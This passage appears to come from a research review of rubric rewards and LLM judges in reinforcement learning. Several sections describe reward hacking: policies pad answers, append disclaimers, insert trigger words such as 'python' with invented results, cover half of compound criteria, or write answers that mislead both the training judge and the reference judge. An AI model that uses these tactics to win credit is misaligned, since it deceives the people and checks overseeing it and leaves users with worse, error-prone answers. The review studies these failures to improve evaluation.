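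A related remedy is to keep the criteria unchanged but judge each one in a separate call. Pan and colleagues found that this raised balanced accuracy from 69.9% to 77.4% with Qwen2.5-32B and from 70.4% to 82.2% with GPT-4.1. However, their benchmark favors separate calls because it includes only criteria on which judges disagreed when they marked a whole list at once. By contrast, Rao and Callison-Burch found that the two methods were within about two points of each other for three judges marking chemistry answers, and neither was consistently better. Mahmoud and colleagues found that agreement with medical experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

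Judging an answer piece by piece can be less accurate than judging it as a whole. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares the two methods for deciding whether a reference text supports an answer. Whole-answer judging was more accurate by 7.25 to 15.5 points on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and by 1.75 to 7 points on QAMPARI, whose questions have long lists of answers. On a third dataset, piecemeal judging did at least as well, mainly because it caught more unsupported answers, which is what soundness requires.

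*Time to REFLECT* (2026) suggests one reason for the mixed results. Judges that looked at individual steps or passages were better at finding local faults such as missing evidence, while judges that saw the whole response were better at noticing that it had drifted off topic. Even a narrow criterion can require the judge to read the whole response. For example, one line anywhere in a long answer can violate "Does not suggest driving him to hospital".

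Splitting a criterion also changes what the rubric rewards, even if every verdict is right. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) sets out a test of this on medical rubrics, dividing a criterion's points equally among its parts and having the same grader mark the same answers again. It predicts that scores will rise for criteria joined by "and" and fall for those joined by "or". For example, if an answer meets one of the two parts of a 4-point criterion, its score should rise from 0 to 2 when the parts were joined by "and", and fall from 4 to 2 when they were joined by "or". Before the split, a judge that overlooks the missing half of an "and" criterion wrongly gives 4 points. Splitting removes that error, but the rubric now awards 2 points for advice that may be useless without the other half, so part of the judge error becomes a possible specification error. Requiring both parts before giving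 any points would avoid this, but it would also rule out partial credit.

A judge can still get a precisely worded criterion wrong. Of the criterion types in RubricEval, GPT-4o was least accurate on those about the order of items, at 61.3%, even though these leave little room for interpretation. Pan and colleagues suggest having programs check the structure of an answer. A program that tests whether items appear in the required order is sound for that narrow claim, whoever wrote the answer. But no simple program can decide whether an answer tells the user to call an ambulance now, so that criterion still needs a judge, even if the rubric splits it into smaller ones.

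## Whether a rubric supplies a fixed ground truth

Even a perfect judge could only determine whether an answer meets the rubric's criteria, not whether those criteria are the right ones. On the verifier view, the criteria are right because they draw on expert knowledge, and a rubric written before training is as fixed as an answer key.

A rubric is fixed in the sense that its text stays the same while the policy trains. An answer key is fixed in that sense too, but the correct answers also don't depend on who wrote the key. If a key gives 42 for a sum that comes to 43, anyone can find the mistake by redoing the sum. Theorem statements can also be wrong, and in the faulty Lean benchmarks an automated check could often prove the error with a counterexample.

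People can check parts of a rubric in this way. A pharmacist can look up whether 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate is a safe first dose, but not whether the dose deserves 5 points and the reason for caution 4, or whether seven criteria are enough. *GAPS* (2025), a medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench because the people who wrote and weighted its criteria gave no transparent reason for their priorities and no formal link to medical evidence. GAPS takes its own criteria from clinical guidelines, which gives them an outside source, but the evidence for a recommendation doesn't determine how much that recommendation matters in a particular answer.

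A rubric can also inherit a mistake from the question. Gunjal and colleagues include a rubric for a chemistry question about how "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The one-sentence reference answer didn't mention them, yet the model that wrote the rubric made explaining immulcifiers an "important" criterion. Under the training weights, an answer that objected to the word instead of explaining it would lose 0.7 of the 5.3 available points. Keeping the rubric fixed preserves the mistake throughout training.

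### Better grading, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether accurate grading would be enough. On 500 prompts, they compared the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with their stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Their reference panel of three frontier models chose between the answers, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

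Of the 432 prompts without ties, the two methods picked the same winner on only 27.8%. On 70%, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. Weak grading is an unlikely explanation, since the same three models judged both ways. The judges' ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest what training changed. The last column gives the change when both models answered HealthBench prompts.

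| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, judging with and without the rubric gave the same winner on 58.5% of prompts. The trained model's HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, while its overall rating without the rubric fell slightly. This shows that physicians' criteria can have the same fault. It doesn't show that training on physicians' rubrics would have been safer, because the model had trained on the same machine-written rubrics in both cases.

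Training with a better judge than GPT-4o-mini cut the drop in overall quality by more than half in both medicine and science. In science the drop shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31, but even there the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

The judges that had no rubric were not given neutral instructions. Their prompt names the five qualities in the table, tells them to count false claims, and says that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. They were in effect applying a general rubric, which penalised padding and error much more heavily than the training rubrics did. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to grade legal work, makes the general point that each grading method is itself a definition of quality, so none can serve as a neutral standard for the others.

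The loss of accuracy is the hardest part of the result to dismiss as a difference in taste, since few people would defend a medical reward that encourages more false statements. But the result still rests on the judgments of a panel of models, and no physicians compared the two sets of answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers some support, since two other judges without a rubric also preferred an untrained model's medical answers, though those judges were models too.

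### Required and forbidden content

The most plausible explanation for the decline is that the rubrics rewarded responses for including required content but penalized errors very little. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts by what the judge had to check. Criteria for required content carried 90.2% of the weight, criteria about errors or forbidden content carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group.

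| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of something forbidden | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
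| Factual correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can append to almost any medical answer. Overall, training raised the share of required-content criteria the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for errors and forbidden content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Suppose a rubric has 100 points, including 5 for each of 18 required facts and 4 for containing no false statement. If a policy adds ten claims, of which three match required facts and one is false, it gains 15 points and loses 4, so it has an incentive to add them. A second false claim loses no further points, because the answer has already failed the only criterion that forbids false statements. Raising that criterion's weight would increase the penalty for the first false claim without adding any penalty for later ones.

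The trained model's answers fit this pattern. Their average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more of the required-content criteria were also longer (correlation 0.53) and contained more incorrect claims (correlation 0.20). The share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met (−0.01). Longer answers apparently contained more mistakes because they made more claims, each about as reliable as before.

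This evidence is all correlational, as the team points out. The team didn't train a model with rebalanced weights or extra penalties, so it can't say how much of the decline the imbalance caused. The table also shows that the two kinds of judging disagreed even about accuracy, where there should be a fact of the matter. After training, answers met the factual-correctness criteria slightly more often, but the judges without a rubric rated their accuracy lower.

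Adding penalties may also be difficult, because listing the ways an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should contain. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the machine-written pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a model writing a rubric struggles to anticipate the mistakes another model will make. The test may also have understated the benefit of pitfall criteria, since required content makes up 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's own rubrics.

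### Who writes the rubric

Scores vary with who wrote the rubric and whether the writer had a reference answer, which suggests that a rubric doesn't record a fixed truth. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, model-written rubrics gave scores of 32.0% without reference answers and 35.9% with them, compared with 34.8% for physicians' rubrics. The reference answer mattered more than the size of the model writing the rubric. In a separate comparison without references, six models' rubrics gave scores from 31.1% to 34.2%, and those from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (31.9%) were nearly as useful as those from a model ten times larger (32.7%).

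The result is some evidence that a model with a reference answer writes rubrics as well as a doctor does, because the test also used physicians' rubrics and so should have favoured training on them. But a lead of 1.1 points on 1,000 prompts is small, and the score measures only agreement with HealthBench's standard. Yang and colleagues consider it an open question whether the finding extends to professions where experts contest the reference answers.

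The weights don't seem well established either. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

Human authorship made a much larger difference in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. Judges using model-written rubrics picked the preferred answer about 58% of the time, and human-written rubrics raised this by 27 points. But the team chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Ordinary judges scored between 40% and 50% on the set, no better than guessing, so the gap is probably smaller on everyday answers.

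The human rubrics in that study were also filtered. Two annotators independently wrote criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept only those that had consensus and removed any that seemed subjective. This process produces a clear standard partly by discarding whatever people disagreed about. The judges still chose the wrong answer about 15% of the time.

Machine authorship itself may not cause the gap. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) presents an automatic method that narrows it from 24.1 points to 0.3 on the same benchmark. Human rubrics still did better on rare safety distinctions, such as when to refuse a request, where mistakes may matter most.

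A carelessly written rubric can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing between answers fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it used naively generated rubrics. They also cite evidence that the rubrics one model writes are consistent with each other but differ markedly from another model's. The standard of quality therefore depends on which model writes the rubrics.

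### Whether experts agree

HealthBench has about the strongest claim to expert authority of any rubric collection. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares its own Chinese medical benchmark with HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Yet physicians agreed with each other only 55% to 75% of the time on whether answers met such criteria, and a model grader agreed with physicians at rates in the same range.

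Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the source of the disagreement in 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. Each of the 29,511 cases paired an answer with one of 34 consensus criteria, and usually two physicians judged it. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who said "met" at random at that rate would disagree 35% of the time. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, though not by a wide margin.

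Most of the variance in verdicts (81.8%) was specific to the particular case. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% and differences between physicians for 2.4%, so disagreement didn't come mainly from some physicians being stricter than others. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Arithmetic alone would produce some of this pattern, but part of it remained after Borgohain and Mariathas corrected for that.

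They also found that missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer and more complete prompts might therefore reduce disagreement among physicians, but probably not by much, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variance.

These disputes concern whether an answer meets an agreed criterion, not the earlier choice of which criteria to include. Disagreement was above average, at 25.8%, for criteria about emergency referrals, which matter most in the chest-pain example. A developer can still train on one physician's verdict or on a majority's, but which answer earns the reward would then depend on whom the developer asked.

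Experts may also recognise quality that their own criteria miss. Yang and colleagues used different prompts to have Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers either scored the answers with expert-written rubrics or chose the better of two. The rankings from their choices matched the intended order almost perfectly, with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, while those from the rubric scores barely matched it, at 0.150. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring.

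The gap looks smaller for single judgments. The answer intended to be better won 66.9% of direct comparisons and 54.2% of comparisons based on rubric scores, where guessing would give 50%. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, adds that prompting for quality changed every aspect of the answers together, which helps a grader who relies on a general impression. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are better suited to detecting those differences. No one had validated these rubrics against graded answers. The review also cites a study of US law exams in which comparing answers using the rubric was no better than ordinary rubric scoring.

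Real-world outcomes can help settle such disputes in some fields. Chen and colleagues describe a study that compared rubric dimensions with business conversion rates. Some dimensions tracked the outcome closely and others hardly at all, so a rubric could have experts' full agreement and still include criteria that barely predict conversion. In many other fields, outcomes are a poor guide. A strong legal brief can lose because the facts are bad, and a patient may recover despite bad advice.

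### A certificate in place of ground truth

ImpossibleRubrics, which Qin and colleagues released in September 2026, avoids some of this difficulty by checking only whether an answer claims more than a small set of documents supports, not whether it is good overall. Each of its 169 tasks calls for a conclusion that the documents can't justify, for instance because the evidence is insufficient, the sources conflict or the question has a false premise. Each task's certificate records that limit.

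The model that writes the rubric sees the question and documents but not the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an attacking answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores both the attacking answer and an honest one, and a checker decides whether the attacking answer violates the certificate.

Among the eleven rubric writers, attacks succeeded least often against rubrics by Claude Opus 5 (8%) and most often against those by GPT-5.4-mini (26%). Successful attacks were concentrated in a few kinds of task. For the three Claude models with results broken down by task type, attacks succeeded on 52% to 60% of tasks with insufficient evidence and on none of those with a false premise. The writers evidently recognised false premises more easily than missing evidence.

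The standard also depended on which draft of a rubric Qin and colleagues happened to use. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 harder tasks, with the same prompt every time. On 27 of those tasks, attacks succeeded against some of the rubrics and failed against others.

The rubrics written from the certificates withstood all 45 attacks, but this is little evidence that the certificates are right, because each rubric and its final check came from the same certificate. An early certificate, for a question about vitamin D, wrongly accepted a confident "No, it does not reduce mortality" when the evidence was merely insufficient, and the team corrected it. A later audit found that three of the "honest" comparison answers didn't fully match their certificates or the documents.

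The last experiment bears most directly on whether a written standard is fixed. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics, the attacking answers and their scores, and changed only the final checker. The attack success rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. All three read the same certificates and agreed on the 15 violations that Opus had found, but at least one of them reported a violation in 36 of the 45 answers. The true success rate is unknown. A human rater agreed with the Opus checker on 38 of 40 answers in an earlier sample, but the rater was one of the benchmark's authors and had not seen the disputed answers.

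The rubrics' faults did less damage when no one was trying to exploit them. In a small test on 18 tasks, an ordinary model wrote five answers to each task without seeing the rubric. The answer with the highest rubric score violated the certificate 27.8% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a random choice. Whenever at least one of the five answers was honest, the rubric ranked an honest one first. A flawed rubric can therefore be useful for choosing among a few answers. Qin and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which searches much more widely.

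### The finite-criteria theorem

Some researchers go further and argue that no fixed list of criteria could be adequate. They cite a theorem by Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, which introduces a method for generating new criteria for each prompt. Take any finite list of criteria c₁, …, cₙ and use it for all prompts and answers. Then there is a possible true reward R, which varies from answer to answer, such that

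correlation(R, w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ + constant) = 0

for every choice of weights that gives a varying score. The best weighted sum predicts R no better than guessing its average every time.

To prove this, we can subtract each criterion's average and treat the result as a vector with one entry for every possible prompt and answer. The n vectors span at most n dimensions. There are far more possible answers than criteria, so some direction is at right angles to all n vectors, and R can be any reward that points in that direction. For example, suppose four answers are equally common and the only criterion is that an answer uses numbered steps. The first two answers use them, and the first and third are good. Half the numbered answers are then good, as are half the others, so the criterion doesn't help predict which answers are good.

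Chen and colleagues conclude from this that as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric stays aligned with the true reward approaches zero, however carefully someone designs it. But the theorem shows only that every list of criteria fails for some reward, which the proof constructs after the list is fixed. It doesn't give a probability of alignment. One could get a result like theirs by drawing rewards at random from all directions. With 10,000 equally likely answers, ten independent criteria would then explain about 0.1% of the variance in reward on average. But people choose criteria they expect to be related to quality, so a random direction is a poor model of what they want.

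Criteria can also be informative when their weighted sum has zero correlation with quality. Suppose either of two drugs would help a patient, but taking both is dangerous, and four answers recommend neither drug, only the first, only the second, and both. If the rubric has one criterion for each drug, no weighted sum correlates with quality, but the two verdicts together show which answers are good. The problem comes from adding the verdicts, and a rule that requires exactly one drug would fix it without any new criterion.

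The theorem gives no reason to prefer adaptive criteria either. Once the method for writing and applying them is settled, it assigns a single score to every prompt and answer. That score can be treated as a list with one criterion, so the same proof produces a reward uncorrelated with it. The proof also applies to a proof checker's verdicts. Adaptive criteria can avoid this result only by using information about the true reward, and Gupta and colleagues only conjecture, informally, that they can. They present their theorems as insight into how fixed criteria might fail and don't claim to refute the performance of fixed criteria in practice.

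Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with the same generic criteria for every prompt, such as that the response is concise and contains correct information. It did worse than models trained on prompt-specific rubrics, and they attribute this to the generic criteria missing what each prompt required.

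## Whether the judge stays accurate as the policy changes

The Lean kernel's guarantee covers every possible proof, so it holds throughout training. A judge's accuracy is only an average over the answers someone tested it on. Even though the judge stays the same, its accuracy can fall during training as the policy shifts toward answers that the judge wrongly credits.

### From 5% of answers to most of them

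The judge in the chest-pain example mistakes "consider emergency help" for an instruction to call an ambulance now. Suppose that 20% of the untrained policy's answers resemble A, which gives the right instruction and gets a reward of 0.75. Another 75% resemble C, which doesn't give it and gets 0.25. The remaining 5% resemble D, which gets 0.92 instead of 0.50 because of the judge's error. A test before training would find the judge wrong about the ambulance criterion in 5% of answers.

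The table applies the earlier formula for a KL penalty, starting probability × e^(reward/β), where a smaller β means harder optimisation.

| | Like A (right instruction) | Like C (rightly rejected) | Like D (wrongly credited) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| β = 0.5 | 37% | 51% | 13% |
| β = 0.2 | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| β = 0.1 | 43% | 1% | 56% |
| β = 0.05 | 12% | 0% | 88% |

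At β = 0.1, the same judge gives the wrong verdict on 56% of the answers. With correct verdicts, 96% of answers would resemble A at that β. Moderate training still helps, since the share of answers with the right instruction rises from 20% to 53% before falling.

D takes over because the error makes it score higher than A. If the error had only raised D's score to match A's, the ratio of D to A would have stayed at one to four, and D could never have exceeded 20% of answers.

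### Which errors training spreads

A real policy learns habits that carry over from one prompt to the next, rather than adjusting the probability of each answer separately. An error in the judge is therefore much more dangerous if one habit can trigger it on every prompt.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an exact checker for decimal arithmetic. Their policies solved about 20% of the problems at the start and about 90% after training with the correct checker. One faulty checker also accepted answers that were roughly right. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy wrote, and the policy's accuracy stalled below the level reached with the correct checker.

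Other checkers accepted any answer containing a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6% with correct checking, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". A policy can write "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but to get "python" into its answers, the policy learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result.

A wrong answer containing "python" earned no more than a right answer, so the simple ratio argument would predict a stalemate. But the policy has to choose a habit before it knows whether the answer will be right. The average reward for a habit is

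chance of being right + chance of being wrong × chance that the checker accepts it anyway

Early in training, honest calculation earned about 0.2 and writing "python" earned 1.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value, the checker made fewer errors at first but trained a worse policy, probably because it pushed every estimate in the same direction. A high error rate late in training wasn't always harmful either. Using the exact checker at one step in ten mostly fixed the stalled runs, even though the faulty checker still came to accept almost everything. The policy had learned both to trigger the error and to solve the problem. In the runs that otherwise collapsed, the exact checker was needed at every second step to prevent collapse.

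Zhang's study of leaky test suites, published in July 2026, is the best evidence that a checker's errors need not spread. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses. Programs that passed the small test set but failed the larger one made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. The share stayed flat in one other model family and fell slightly in another. It also did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps, though for one of the two models tested, the experiment would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

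This is probably because no single habit exploits many test suites. Each suite has its own gaps, and all 55 confirmed wrong programs from the largest persistent source of errors were different. Untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so training seems to have kept existing mistakes without teaching new ones. The study covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short programming tasks, and a more capable policy might find exploits that these models could not.

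Rubric judges are easier to exploit because the same tricks, such as covering half of a compound criterion or hinting at a claim without stating it, can win credit on thousands of unrelated prompts. Their errors are therefore likely to grow more like those of the "python" checker than those of the test suite.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this growth directly. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts in each domain. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but had not done so at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is then

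(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If an answer newly earns 5 points for the ambulance criterion and 1 point for keeping the patient seated, and the whole panel rejects only the ambulance credit, the rate is 5/6, or 83%. Counting only new credit shows what training is currently teaching and excludes mistakes the judge already made about the untrained model.

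| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the credit the policy had newly gained. Repeating the run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave nearly the same curve, with the rejected share starting near 39% and rising about 25 points, even though the larger policies wrote better answers by the panel's standard.

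A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that the judge is making more mistakes. Suppose 100 points of new credit include 39 wrong ones. If genuine gains later shrink from 61 points to 21 while the wrong ones stay at 39, the rate rises to 65% (39 of 60). Genuine gains did slow, since the panel's score levelled off. But the total number of wrongly credited criteria also grew, so the slowdown can't fully explain the higher rate.

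If untrained answers met about 30% of the criteria, then roughly 31% of GPT-4o-mini's credits in medicine and 44% in science were wrong before training, compared with about 15% and 17% for GPT-OSS-120B. At the first checkpoint, GPT-4o-mini's new credits were already less reliable than its credits before training, and they got worse. GPT-OSS-120B's new credits stayed close to the starting level, especially in medicine. The comparison is rough because the pre-training figures count criteria that a majority of the panel rejected, while the exploitation rates count only those that all three members rejected, which makes the exploitation rates look lower.

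The weak judge's results fit the view that exploitation is delayed rather than bounded. The exploitation rate eventually leveled off at 65%, but at that rate most new credit is still wrong. The same policy's HealthBench score also fell late in training, so a flat exploitation rate does not limit how much quality is lost.

The strong judge's results fit the bounded view, and they would support a rough limit if the share of reward gains that are wrong stayed flat as training continued. A reward that starts at 0.3 can rise by at most 0.7. If 20% of each gain were wrong, and the policy never lost and regained credit, wrong credit could add no more than 0.14. But this would limit only errors in applying the rubric, not the harm from what the rubric leaves out, and rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong judge. A flat rate also fits the delayed view,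 because the policy may not yet have found a habit that fools the judge, which is hard to rule out with one training run per combination of judge and domain.

All of this assumes the panel stays accurate. It was compared with human experts on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not on answers from a policy trained on rubrics. If the trained policy's answers mislead the panel too, the true exploitation rate is higher than the measured one.

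### Answers that also mislead the reference judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) reports a clear case of this. The reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller Qwen3 models as judges. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others had been trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, and wrote out their own before scoring. The researchers then trained three policies against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps.

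Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason ended in severe reward hacking. The training judge's scores approached the maximum while the reference judge's scores fell. Larger training judges generally delayed the exploitation, with reference scores peaking higher and declining later, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor an added KL penalty prevented the decline.

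The policies trained by the reasoning judges earned higher scores from the reference judge as training went on, with slow gains at first and steep ones after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read 100 answers from the most successful policy, they found a consistent pattern of answers that failed to do what the user had asked and misled the judge about their quality. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to guard against this pattern, without success.

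The same answers also scored well with a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing portion of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared this 8-billion-parameter policy's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy won about 90% of the time, which placed it above several much stronger models. The other two policies scored lower, so the most striking result comes from a single starting model.

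When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without having them imitate the reference judge's reasoning, the policies exploited only the training judge, and the reference judge scored them poorly. Imitation seems to have helped policies exploit both judges, plausibly because it copied the reference judge's weaknesses into the training judge. If so, distilling a training judge from the reference judge makes the reference less useful as an independent check.

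Policies trained against a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge hacked it in much the same way whether or not it had a rubric for each request. The rubrics, written by the reference judge, raised the judge's agreement with the reference from 0.42 to 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha) before it had any special training, but only from 0.88 to 0.90 afterward. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge had almost the same agreement, 0.89, yet policies trained against it won high scores from the reference judge. Agreement on a fixed set of answers did not predict this difference.

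The judge here used the rubric to give one overall score, so this was not quite a test of the rubric reward. Separate verdicts may be harder to manipulate, because an answer that persuades a judge of its general merit still has to get credit for specific content, such as telling the user to call an ambulance. But the reference judge that these answers misled is the same model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. Their medical runs ended at about step 475, while the misleading answers became highly successful only after 700 steps or more. The two studies' steps aren't equivalent, but the comparison makes the flat exploitation rate less reassuring. No one seems to have trained a policy on separate verdicts for long enough to find out whether it would learn to manipulate them.

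### Better answers are harder to rank

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on another model's answers may learn to favour superficial features of that model's style. They expect a rubric to ignore such features and work equally well on answers from any source, because it lists only what matters for quality. If they are right, a rubric should also stay accurate as the policy's own style changes.

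Their own measurements are less encouraging. They tested how often rubrics and GPT-4.1 picked the same answer from a pair, using 1,000 prompts. The pairs of weaker answers came from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model they later trained, and the pairs of stronger ones came from the more capable Qwen3-8B.

| Rubric | Weaker pairs | Stronger pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 66.2% | 40.3% |
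| Refined with one pair of good answers | 67.9% | 42.2% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 66.7% | 45.8% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 68.9% | 49.2% |
| Refined with four more varied excellent pairs | 69.8% | 47.9% |

Accuracy was 20 to 26 points lower on the stronger pairs, which are closer to what a successful policy would write. Refining the rubrics narrowed the gap only a little. The team counted ties as errors, so the scores below 50% don't mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing. If a rubric ranked 70% of untied pairs correctly, a score of 40.3% would mean that 42% of pairs were tied. Ties do less harm than reversed rankings because they only leave GRPO without a training signal. But a reward can still become less informative as a policy improves, even without exploitation.

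The argument also covers only the rubric, not the model that applies it. Even when a criterion doesn't involve style, the model reads the whole answer, and the answer's tone or length may affect its judgment.

Gupta and Joshi report a similar decline in a study of models that check answers without a reference solution. As the models writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that one checker correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17%. The stronger models made more convincing mistakes, even though the study involved no training that could have rewarded them for fooling the checker.

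### Policies that grade themselves

The policy and the judge can also be the same model. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), an agent hands out a subtask with a weighted rubric, which it writes before seeing any of the work. A separate call to the same model scores the result. The rubric stays fixed for that subtask, but the judge changes whenever training updates the policy. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) rewards a policy partly for meeting criteria it wrote itself. The paper acknowledges the risk that the policy will write a few trivial criteria, and combines this reward with one from an outside rubric.

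*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* directly tests self-grading with rubrics. Qwen3-8B trained on HealthBench prompts with Qwen3-8B as its judge, and ended up scoring below the untrained model. Before training, the judge's agreement with three frontier models on the benchmark's hard questions had an F1 of about 0.76, a score that penalizes both wrongly given and wrongly withheld credit. Gemma 4 26B, a judge from a different model family, also scored 0.76 and trained one of the best policies.

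The paper doesn't explain the failure, so self-grading may have had little to do with it. The result also seems somewhat at odds with Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, where Qwen-7B-Instruct graded a policy from the same family and the resulting model was slightly better than those trained with larger Qwen judges.

The paper's main finding is that Gemma 4 26B came within about one point of the best judge on average across medical, legal and financial tasks, at roughly 1% of the frontier models' grading cost. This seriously challenges the idea that only expensive judges are safe. Frontier models that took no part in training gave the final scores, so the gains didn't depend on the training judge's scores. But those models applied the same kind of rubric, most judges had only one run, and the study included no dedicated test for exploitation. The study shows that a cheap judge can be good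 enough for about 100 steps, but problems could still appear later.

In mathematics, researchers can check self-graded rewards against the right answers. A common method samples several answers and rewards those that match the majority. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment on a small set of problems in which this raised accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2%. In a longer run on more data, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. As the policy grew more confident in its wrong answers, those answers won the majority vote more often.

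Neither freezing the self-judge nor updating it reliably prevents exploitation. In another reviewed study, a policy earned reward for answers that a model rated as convincing. When the judge was a frozen copy of the policy, the policy began exploiting it near step 100. A judge that changed with the policy held up for the full 150 steps, but similar judges collapsed in longer runs elsewhere. Outside evidence worked much better. When one method required a Lean proof of the majority answer, the trained models averaged 35.4%, compared with 35.6% for models trained on the true answers.

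Zhang tested whether models are particularly bad at spotting their own mistakes by asking two frontier models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed weak tests. The measure was AUC, the chance of ranking a random correct program above a random wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. The two models scored 0.89 and 0.79 on a small model's programs, but only 0.62 and 0.64 on their own.

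When the two models judged each other's programs, each did about as badly as it had on its own, and all four scores fell between 0.59 and 0.64. The difference was too small to distinguish from zero, though the models may still have a modest blind spot for their own work. The programs were apparently hard to judge because a strong model had written them, so replacing a self-judge with an equally capable outsider might help less than developers hope.

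### Testing the judge on current answers

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's errors on the policy's own answers at both the start and the end of training. *VeriFine* (2026), a method for training models to reason about physical environments, does this during training. It tracks real progress on a separate set of problems, using a judge built from human annotations. If the training judge's reward keeps rising while progress on those problems stalls, it collects new answers from the updated policy, especially ones the training judge scores with low confidence or inconsistently. It then uses both good and bad examples to improve the training judge.

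Where human labels are too expensive, developers can at least use judges that had no part in training. Bansal and colleagues used two such judges, which confirmed the rubric's gains at every rubric weight and both retrieval depths. Those judges were also hard to mislead, because the policy wrote only search queries and a separate, frozen model wrote the answers. A policy that writes the answers itself has far more opportunity to influence the judge.

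## What theory says about a limit on exploitation

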